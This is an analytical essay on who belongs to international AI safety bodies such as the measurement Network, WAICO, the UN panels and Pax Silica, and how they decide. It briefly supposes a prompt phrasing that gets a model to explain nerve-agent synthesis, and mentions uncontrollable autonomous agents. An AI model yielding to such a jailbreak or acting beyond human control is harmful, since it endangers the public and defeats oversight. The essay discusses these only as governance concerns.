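# Membership of international AI safety bodies: members, observer states, legitimacy and effective decisions

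## What membership decides, and which bodies exist

Since 2023 governments have set up several international bodies to deal with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some compare methods of testing models, some collect evidence about risks, and two are based on treaties that could one day bind their parties. Each has had to decide who can join, who can only observe and who makes decisions, and their rules differ widely.

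The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Ten members run it. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, has its seat in Shanghai. Thirty-eight states had signed its founding agreement by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The United Nations has 193 member states, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026.

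The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists the Network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also announces the change to the Network's present name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya is the only one of these ten members among WAICO's first 37 signatories, as listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Of the three bodies, only the UN includes both the United States and China.

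A government's choice of forum settles much of the outcome before any discussion begins. Suppose it wants a common test for whether a model can help an amateur mount a cyberattack. The Network would give it colleagues who run such tests professionally, but none from China. WAICO includes China and a good part of Asia and Africa, but no G7 government. The UN includes all of these countries, but many of its members have no institute that could run the test.

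### What each status allows

A seat in an international body carries several rights, which the body can grant separately. The main ones are to attend, speak, propose texts, see documents, join working groups, vote and block a decision. A *member* takes full part in decisions and can vote or block consensus. An *associate member* shares in the work and some resources but has no vote. An *observer*, which may be a state or an organisation, can attend meetings or working groups but takes no part in decisions. Whether it can also speak, circulate proposals or read drafts varies from body to body, and an observer that sees drafts early may well have more influence than a member that first reads them on the day of the meeting. Some forums have no formal membership. A government that attends one, or endorses its text, is a *participating state*, and its main power is to refuse to endorse the text.

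SESEC reports that the Council, WAICO's decision-making organ, may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. Bangladesh has already chosen that status over membership. But neither SESEC's summary nor the article-by-article account by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) lists what an observer may do. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably settle this.

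Signing a treaty does not make a state a member either. Magliveras explains that, under Article 15, WAICO's agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. China was the first to ratify, in November 2026. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian state news report *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Vesti.ru, 2026). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the day the agreement takes effect, but later attaches that date to the Russian decree. If no third state has ratified the agreement, WAICO strictly has no members, although it has 38 signatories and Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first WAICO summit in Beijing.

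### How a body reaches a decision

Under *consensus*, a body adopts a decision when no member formally objects, so a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Under *majority voting*, each member usually has one vote, and a proposal passes once it clears a threshold, often a half or two-thirds. Under *weighted voting*, some members' votes count for more, usually because they pay more or have more people. Bodies often mix these rules. In the fusion project ITER, for example, the EU holds 45 per cent of the votes and the next-largest holder has 10 per cent, but many issues still need unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*.

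WAICO also mixes consensus and voting. Its Council seeks consensus first. If "every effort" to reach it fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can adopt the decision, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. Objectors have less power in such a body than in a pure consensus body, because everyone knows that a vote can follow.

About 44 per cent of the membership could carry that vote at the lowest lawful attendance, since two-thirds of members must attend and two-thirds of those voting must be in favour. Magliveras puts the number at 13 of the 29 original signatories. That looks like a rounding error, because two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so 20 members must attend, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so 14 must vote in favour. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and the majority 18. Abstentions would lower the number of votes needed if, as is usual, an abstaining state does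 not count as voting. If all 38 members attend and vote, a proposal needs 26 votes and 13 opponents can block it.

Magliveras also warns that a WAICO with only three members could take decisions on a single vote. This depends on the same assumption about abstentions, because two members would form the quorum and both would have to agree unless one abstained. His underlying worry still holds, since a treaty that needs only three ratifications can create a "world" organisation in which two governments make the decisions.

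Equal votes do not give members equal influence over the proposals they vote on. *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), Sytnik's column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, makes this point about WAICO. She writes as a member of Russia's expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, not as an opponent of the project. China hosts the headquarters and is the depositary of the agreement. The agreement provides for no permanent, independent scientific body, although WAICO intends to help align technical standards, and it does not limit the share of funds that a single donor may give. A small member has one vote in the Council but may have no say over who drafts the documents it votes on. The same doubt applies to any body whose secretariat depends on one large host.

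### Legitimacy and effectiveness

Arguments about membership concern a body's legitimacy and its ability to make effective decisions. A body can have more or less of each, and people on both sides use these terms loosely.

A body has *legitimacy* in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning that those it addresses have good moral reason to defer to it. It has legitimacy in the sociological sense if people believe it has this right. A body can have either kind without the other. For example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing in Shanghai, which may well have raised the organisation's standing with other governments but did not make its rules fairer.

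In his work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf popularized the distinction between *input legitimacy* and *output legitimacy*. Input legitimacy is the acceptance a body earns through who takes part and how it makes decisions, while output legitimacy is the acceptance it earns through results. A small testing network can claim output legitimacy if its tests are good, but it has more trouble claiming input legitimacy because billions of people live under governments with no seat in it.

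Even a claim to input legitimacy depends on what one counts. WAICO's first 37 signatories are less than a fifth of the UN's membership, but they have nearly half of the world's people and land, according to an estimate from a Chinese state-linked centre that SESEC cites. Control over the technology is a third measure. Sytnik calls it a paradox that most states take part in discussing the rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards.

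*Decision effectiveness*, the other quality, covers whether a body reaches decisions, how fast it reaches them, and how much they demand of members. A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), was a demanding decision because treaties are legally binding. Yet Magliveras reports that by August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. The EU was still preparing to join in July 2025, the date of the draft in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025).

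The Network has the opposite profile. It dates from November 2024 and completed its first guidance document on good practice around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Twenty months is quick for ten governments, but the document advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, and it obliges no member to do anything. A claim that small bodies are "more effective" needs to specify which of the three parts it is about.

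### The bodies as of December 2026

The most systematic comparison of entry rules is *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper by researchers in Beijing and Rio de Janeiro. It classifies fifteen instruments and institutions by their entry requirement: a test of values, a test of capability, location in a particular region, or none. A *club* is a body that admits only states that meet a test of values, capability or conduct.

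The table draws on their coding and on the founding texts. It lists the UN's two new bodies separately because one consists of experts and the other of governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, shares a row with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which merged its work into the OECD's in 2024. The Hiroshima process is the G7's programme of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. "Unknown" means that a body has withheld the rule or that its public statements do not mention it.

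| Body | Entry test | Members | Decision rule | Do its outputs bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Shared values, in the coding of Guey and colleagues; no published criteria | 10 (July 2026) | Unknown | No |
| AI summit series | The host's invitation | No formal members; 28 states and the EU endorsed the first declaration (2023) | Each state chooses whether to endorse | No |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Appointment as an individual expert | 40 experts | Unknown | No |
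| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN membership | 193 states | Co-chairs' summary | No |
| WAICO | Open to all states; the Council approves applications | 38 signatories (November 2026) | Consensus, then two-thirds of those present and voting | The agreement binds its parties once in force; the force of Council decisions is unknown |
| OECD with GPAI | Invitation to the OECD; shared democratic values for GPAI | 38 in the OECD, 44 in GPAI (2024) | OECD: mutual agreement of all members; GPAI: unknown | No, in the case of the AI principles |
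| G7 Hiroshima process | Fixed group | 7 states and the EU | Consensus, by custom | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council of Europe states, the EU and the other states that helped to draft it; others by invitation | No parties; fewer than half of eligible states had signed (August 2026) | Unknown | Yes, for parties, once in force |

The count for the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, comes from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 sets out the terms of both UN bodies. Its Russian title is *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025).

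Only the two treaties could bind a state, and neither was clearly in force at the dates given. Everything else in the table works by advice, publicity or habit. Votes therefore matter less for now, which may be one reason the Network ran for two years without publishing how it makes decisions. If any of these bodies began to issue rules with legal force, filling the blank cells in the fourth column would become urgent.

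The Global Dialogue and WAICO are also "open to all" in different senses. Every UN member has a place in the Global Dialogue by right, while a state that wants to join WAICO after its founding must apply and be approved by the existing members sitting in the Council. Magliveras finds no criteria for admission in the agreement, so how open WAICO is will depend on how those members use their power.

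Across fifteen cases, Guey and colleagues find that bodies that screen members by shared values concentrate on rights and safety, while bodies open to all put more weight on sovereignty and development. If this is right, a body that chooses its members is also partly choosing its agenda. But the sample is small, and they picked the cases for their prominence. Some of their labels are also debatable. For example, they code the OECD principles as restricting membership by capability, although elsewhere in the text they group the OECD with bodies that share a commitment to democracy and human rights.

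Their draft's score for WAICO is also out of date. The draft dates from June 2026, a month before the signing in Shanghai, and gives WAICO one point out of five for formal structure. The five points are for a published founding text, permanent staff, a source of funds, voting rules and clear membership terms. The agreement Magliveras describes provides all five, at least on paper.

There are four positions in the debate over who should belong to these bodies. Some advocate a small group of like-minded states that already trust one another and have the skill to test frontier systems, and they accept that most of the world will be outside. Others want rival powers in the same body, above all the United States and China, because they think limits on frontier AI mean little if a leading developer does not accept them. Supporters of universal membership argue that these systems will affect every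 state, so every state should have a seat where governments make the rules. Supporters of tiered membership would give some states votes and the rest associate or observer status.

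## The case for a small group of like-minded states

The case for a small group begins with how few countries build frontier AI. The EU's AI law has special rules for the largest general-purpose models. Almost all the developers of such models were American in 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A handful of governments can therefore reach most of the developers, though a group of Western allies has no power over those in China.

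Few governments can test these systems, either. CSIS found that in late 2024 the better-established AI safety institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each and budgets of around $10 million a year, though the UK's budget was far larger, at about $65 million. An institute of 25 people that assigns two of them to bring a new partner up to speed loses 8 per cent of its workforce to that task. CSIS worries about this burden even where the newcomer shares the members' values.

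Supporters also argue that a small group can share sensitive information more safely. Every new member adds people and computers through which a secret can leak. Suppose an institute finds a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Other institutes need the details to check whether other models have the same flaw, but anyone else who obtained them could use them. Developers also have secrets to protect. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that an international body's staff could learn a company's algorithms and training methods through their work, and that hackers could copy whatever data the body stores. Less advanced states might join to learn such secrets, as some believe happened at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

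Trust has limits even among allies, however. CSIS points out that the law may prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models with one another. The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted at its launch qualifies its plans for research, testing, guidance and inclusion with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and it does not commit the ten member governments to sharing test results with one another.

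The remaining argument is that a small group can act faster. CSIS fears that new members would dilute the Network's "nimbleness and consensus". The Future Society, a policy organisation that studied the institutes before the launch, describes in *Safer together* (2024) what close partners could do. They could agree in advance how to contact one another and share data in an emergency. They could also recognise one another's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in ten countries. A government that accepts a foreign test result gives up its own check, which it will do only if it trusts the other institute's competence and intentions.

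Supporters of a small group may still want it to grow. Trager and colleagues advise governments to consider starting with a few participants and adding others over time. An agreement among a few may be the only kind governments can reach soon. It would also give those few a fallback in wider talks. If one government out of a hundred threatens to block a deal, the others can reply that the small group will go ahead anyway.

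### The smallest profitable coalition

Much of what a small group produces will benefit states that contributed nothing to it. If its members develop a reliable test for dangerous capabilities and publish it, every other government can use it too. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He considered people choosing whether to join a common effort, where each does better by staying out, whatever the others do, but gains when others join. He asked how many people have to join before those who do are better off than if nobody had. This number is the *smallest profitable coalition*.

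Suppose that contributing to safety research costs a state 6 and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 2. If k states contribute, each contributor nets 2k − 6 and each state that stays out nets 2k.

| Contributors (k) | Each contributor nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 14 | 20 |

A coalition of three contributors only breaks even, so the smallest coalition that gains has four members. This supports the case for a small group, because four states can make themselves better off without waiting for the other 190.

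However, each of the four would do even better by leaving. It would save its cost of 6 and lose only the 2 it gained from its own contribution, so it would end up with 6 instead of 2. Enlarging the group does not remove this incentive. In a group of ten, a member nets 14 but would get 18 if it left and the other nine kept contributing.

The group therefore needs a *club benefit*, something valuable that it can deny to outsiders. In this example, the benefit has to be worth more than 4 to each member, because a member gains 4 by leaving. It might be test results shared only among members, early warning of a dangerous flaw, or access to members' markets.

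The value of market access depends on how many others are in the group. Suppose each fellow member adds 1 to what a member gets from trade. A state in a group of six then nets 6 from the research (2 × 6 − 6) and 5 from trade, for a total of 11. It would get 10 if it left, so it stays. In a group of five it would get 8 either way. In a group of four it nets 5 and would get 6 by leaving, so it leaves, and the remaining three have even less reason to stay. Four states would all gain from working together, but in this example a member does better by staying than by leaving only once the group has six, so someone has to keep the group together while it grows from four to six.

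Schelling's model treats all participants as alike, but states are not. He does count a participant as two if it affects others, and is affected by them, twice as much as the rest. By that method, a very large economy might count as four or five members, and if it left, a group that seemed to have enough members could fall below the number it needs.

### Certification and the large producer that stays out

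Trager and colleagues have the most developed proposal for supplying club benefits through trade. Their International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's laws meet them and its regulators can enforce them. It would certify whole countries rather than individual companies or models, an approach called *jurisdictional certification*.

National regulators would handle day-to-day oversight. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a certified country would require licences for the most powerful models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Governments with frontier developers would inspect those companies themselves, which would limit how much foreign officials could learn. The organisation could monitor companies for countries that cannot afford such a regulator, but those countries' own courts and ministries would impose any penalties.

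Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A company would then have a commercial reason to want its home country certified. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. If a country falls short of international safety standards, the US regulator can stop its airlines from operating in the United States.

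Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to another. Under this condition, a government that failed to enforce the bans would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports the general approach, though nobody has tried it on AI.

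Trager and colleagues expect certification to become "extremely desirable" if most large markets adopt the import rule, but a large producer country with a big home market may find it less desirable than others do and stay out. If its AI companies make 70 per cent of their sales at home, 10 per cent in other uncertified countries and 20 per cent in certified ones, the import ban can cost them at most that 20 per cent. They may well prefer to lose those sales if the safety standards would delay their products by a year. Bans are also harder to apply to software than to aircraft, as Trager and colleagues concede. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, customs officers can do little to keep it out.

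Export controls could hurt such a producer more if it cannot make the best chips or the machines that produce them, but the club's own companies would lose sales. In December 2026 the Netherlands and France were opposing a US bill, the MATCH Act, which would further restrict what the Dutch firm ASML can sell to Chinese chipmakers, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Allies that quarrel over export controls on a rival would probably also quarrel over controls that enforce a safety standard.

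How much the outsider matters depends on what the group is trying to do, as two of Schelling's examples show. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others use the light for free. But when whalers agree to limit their catch and enough others keep hunting, restraint is not worthwhile however many whalers agree to it. Developing better tests is like building the lighthouse, because a missing producer is a nuisance but the tests still work. A limit on what companies may build is more like the whaling agreement. If an outsider's unrestricted models reduce the value of each state's restraint from 2 to 1, the smallest profitable coalition rises from four members to seven. If they reduce it to 0.5, the coalition needs thirteen members, more than the Network has.

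The proposal dates from 2023, when China was the large producer that people expected to stay out. Since then, US membership has become doubtful too. In June 2026 the United States led nearly three dozen countries in a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Without the United States, a certification club would lack jurisdiction over most of the companies CSIS had in mind, and it would have to threaten its members' most important ally with an import ban.

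### The Network as the working example

The Network comes closest to this position in practice. It began at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 with the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the project there. CSIS reports that Germany and Italy signed the statement and were potential members. In September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced the final list of members, which included Kenya but not Germany or Italy. The ten members first met in San Francisco that November.

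It is hard to find a single test that explains why the group includes Kenya and Australia but not Germany or Italy. Germany and Italy are rich democracies and members of the G7, while neither Kenya nor Australia had said whether it would set up a safety institute, according to CSIS. CSIS gives no reason for the choice, so the following explanations are guesses. Germany and Italy have an indirect voice because the EU is a member, and another EU country beside France might have made the group look too European. Kenya gave the group an African member, which fits the mission statement's emphasis on cultural and linguistic diversity.

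The Network had no written rule on admission. Its mission statement does not cover the subject, and *Safer together* urged the members to settle "clear criteria and terms for membership" at their first meeting. CSIS proposed that applicants should have to show minimum expertise and capacity, a test that Kenya and Australia might have failed. The Network appears to have published no admission rules since then, so a government can ask to join but cannot know what would count in its favour.

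The members chose the Network's new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government said the name reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. The new name omits the word "safety", which may have made membership easier for an American administration wary of regulation, although the official announcement gives no such reason. At the same meeting, the UK became Network Coordinator. A year earlier, CSIS had urged the United States to earn leadership of the group by committing the most time and money, partly because the practices the group shaped would mainly affect American companies.

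In Schelling's terms, the Network's survival is surprising because it can deny few benefits to outsiders. Members get direct contact with one another's experts and take part in joint tests, but anyone can read the guidance they publish. The most likely explanation is that members give up little. A government that runs a testing institute for its own purposes gives up only some staff time to compare notes with others. In the earlier example, if a state gave up 1 instead of 6 by contributing, it would gain even if nobody else took part, and it would have no reason to leave. The Network's survival is therefore weak evidence that a small group could hold together under more demanding obligations, such as delaying a model or giving up a market.

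### Selection by supply chain

The United States has since built another small group on a different basis. Pax Silica aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and the EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

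On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which appears in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Six of the ten also belong to the Network, and the other four are India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Canada, the EU, France and Kenya belong to the Network but did not sign. This list may soon be out of date, because the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

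The signatories call themselves "aligned partners". They are aligned on keeping sensitive technology away from "hostile actors" and on protecting the ports, power supplies and networks on which the AI industry depends. The declaration does not mention democracy or human rights, so Gulf monarchies can belong as well as democracies. Chips, capital and energy matter more to the group than a government's views on AI risk. One of the five proposed working groups would deal with the security and resilience of AI, but there is no plan for the signatories to test models together. They also did not settle on a name for the technology. The declaration uses "super intelligence", as the US government now does, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

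Pax Silica could offer its members benefits that are easy to withhold, such as investment and reliable access to advanced technology. The Network has a safety purpose but few benefits to withhold. The scheme of Trager and colleagues needs a single body with both a safety purpose and benefits it can withhold, but the governments concerned have so far kept the two separate. In principle, they could combine them, for example by making access to chips conditional on a country's safety rules. The San Francisco Declaration contains no such condition, and its first proposed working group is on "pro-innovation" policy.

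China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" when reporters asked about the declaration, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Many governments that have no dispute with the United States could make a similar complaint about any small group.

### Objections

A small group's rules may affect people who had no part in making them. For example, CSIS suggested that the EU might use the Network's work when writing its code of practice for frontier developers. A definition that ten institutes had agreed on could then affect any company that wanted to sell a large model in Europe, wherever it was based. Trager and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, which has influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. They also accept that everyone has a stake in how states govern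 AI, but that many people currently have no meaningful say.

Supporters can reply that these countries may be worse off without such a group. If the governments that host frontier developers do not agree on rules, each will write its own or write none, and outsiders will have no say then either. A country with no institute also gains if others find a dangerous flaw before a model reaches its hospitals. Trager and colleagues would also give outsiders some influence. They want the board of their proposed organisation to include countries without frontier developers, and they suggest regional quotas for its staff.

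The reply is convincing for a body that only publishes advice, because a government that dislikes the advice can ignore it. It is much less convincing for a club that uses trade, because a country that rejects the club's standard would lose customers and perhaps its supply of chips, so its consent would count for little. The same threat makes members stay, and it is hard to see how a small group could penalise leaving without also harming outsiders. Excluding countries also has a practical drawback. CSIS, which favours limits on entry, thinks developing countries could point to risks that the current members have missed.

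The other main objection is that like-minded governments do not stay like-minded. *Safer together* warned before the Network's launch that political shifts could lead institutes to stop working together, which would harm any institute that had come to rely on another's expertise. The US administration that founded the Network left office two months after the launch, and its successor has put growth ahead of regulation. In December 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen named both the United States and China as countries that had restricted access to advanced technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Her Commission had signed the Pax Silica declaration less than six months earlier. Shared interests in a supply chain do not seem to prevent such disputes. The Netherlands also opposes the MATCH Act, although it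 was a Pax Silica participant by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

Kenya raises a milder version of the problem, since it has also signed WAICO's founding agreement. This does not necessarily mean that it has changed sides, but if members share secrets because they trust one another's political alignments, they will have to decide how much a second membership matters.

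Defenders of the small group can point out that the Network kept all ten members through the change of government in Washington. Technical staff can go on comparing methods while their ministers disagree. This suggests that narrow, technical work survives politics better than broad commitments do, although the members stayed together partly because they asked little of one another.

A group that wanted to ask more of its members could try to bind future governments. It would help if certified countries wrote the trade bans into their own law, as suggested, because a new government would have to repeal the law before it could stop enforcing the standard. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key country left, others might follow, and that losing a few large markets could weaken or end the agreement. A small group contains few large markets, so a single election in one of them could determine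 whether the group lasts.

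## The case for including rival powers

A group of allies can set limits for its own developers but not for a rival's. Supporters of a wider body therefore argue that a state should belong if it can cause or prevent serious harm with frontier AI, whatever its politics. By that test, the United States and China are the first candidates for membership. China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, appealed to a similar idea in October 2026 when he said that the two countries have "both the capability and the responsibility" to govern AI well, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

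Suppose two leading producers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a system that causes a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. If one producer accepts strict limits that cut its own chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 11 per cent, and if both accept them, it falls to about 2 per cent.

In this example, restraint by one producer reduces the total risk somewhat, but the risk could remain almost unchanged if the limits drive business to the other producer. Suppose customers and engineers leave the careful producer, and its competitor grows so fast that its own chance of disaster rises to 18 per cent. The total risk is then back at almost 19 per cent, and the careful producer has lost its customers for nothing. A government that expects this will probably refuse to limit its own companies unless its rival does the same.

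The case for including a rival depends largely on how close it is to the leader. In September 2026 President Trump put the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, it would take about a year for a Chinese developer to pass an American limit on the most capable systems. Allies could use that year to prepare defences, but the limit would not last without China. The lead may also be smaller than Trump thinks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, took the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 as confirmation that China's frontier systems could compete globally.

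A capacity test would produce an odd list of members. Kenya would probably fail it, while the Netherlands might pass because ASML's chipmaking machines give it some power to prevent harm. The list would also differ by technology. On his trip to Asia in November 2026, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin together, and the three agreed to keep discussing nuclear risks. But Trump described guardrails for AI as a matter for Xi and himself, "the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

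### From Bletchley to San Francisco

China attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite "some fierce opposition" (DigiChina, *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, 2025). Elmgren and Guest write in *Where's China’s AI Safety Institute?* that some US officials were reportedly among the opponents. The Chinese government sent a delegation of academics led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the summit's declaration.

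China took a smaller part in what came next. Its representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments, but the government did not sign the statement that led to the Network. That month, US and Chinese officials also met separately to discuss AI risk and agreed to meet again. China was therefore willing to talk about it with its main rival, but stayed out of the group that would do the technical work.

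The hosts did not invite China to the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but their government had no status there. DigiChina attributes China's absence at least partly to its lack of an AI safety institute. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because the hosts invited Australia and Kenya, which had no institute either. Elmgren and Guest point out that Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. The hosts could have made the same exception for China.

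China had its own reasons to hesitate over creating a national institute. Elmgren and Guest, writing in the week of the San Francisco meeting, describe institutes in Beijing and Shanghai that were competing for the national role. They also think that China's leaders disliked the idea of copying a British and American invention. Creating an institute to join a Western-led group and then not being invited would also have been embarrassing. The possibility of an American veto thus gave China a reason not to create an institute, and others had a reason not to invite a country without one.

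### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China broke this deadlock in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched alongside the AI summit in Paris. The organisers presented it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China in discussions abroad. It also advises the government.

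It is less clear whom the association represents. Its leading figures include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. Yao publicly called for a Chinese institute in July 2024. The association lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. So it gives a platform to well-connected experts, several of whom have warned of catastrophic risks. But it leaves out the Beijing institute that wanted the national role and hosted the UK's institute in October 2024. None of its eight members is a commercial developer.

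Foreign partners do not know what CnAISDA can promise. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, according to Singer and colleagues, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its coalition structure is not the problem, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Before CnAISDA existed, Elmgren and Guest wrote that a single Chinese counterpart would save foreigners from guessing which organisation mattered and would have a routine way to get decisions from senior party officials. CnAISDA offers the first benefit, but there is little sign of the second.

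It also does not test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. A British tester who wanted to compare results on dangerous chemistry would have to approach a member that runs such tests, such as CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory. Singer and colleagues say that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The members also test for things that a British institute would not count as safety, such as answers that harm China's national image. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so two institutes can agree to cooperate on *anquan* but have different work in mind.

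Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and has an arm that works with the military industry. A foreign institute that sent the association a sensitive test would want to know whether this member could see it.

The association's launch did not bring China into the Network. When the US and Chinese governments began to talk seriously about AI in 2026, they assigned the talks to their trade negotiators.

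### The US–China dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything.

China's commerce ministry says that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue and held its first session during trade talks on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But the US administration called the November talks the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two sides agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that September week, as Xinhua's *Urgent*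 (2026) reported.

The channel is the most concrete result so far, but the governments left most of it undefined. The White House gave no start date, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted. Bessent named some possible subjects for the dialogue, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments have an interest in stopping these threats, whichever of them is ahead.

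On 10 November Bessent went further, saying that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be close to the Network's work. If it happens, China will get directly from the United States some of what it cannot get as an outsider to the Network.

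Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. According to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control.

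Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026).

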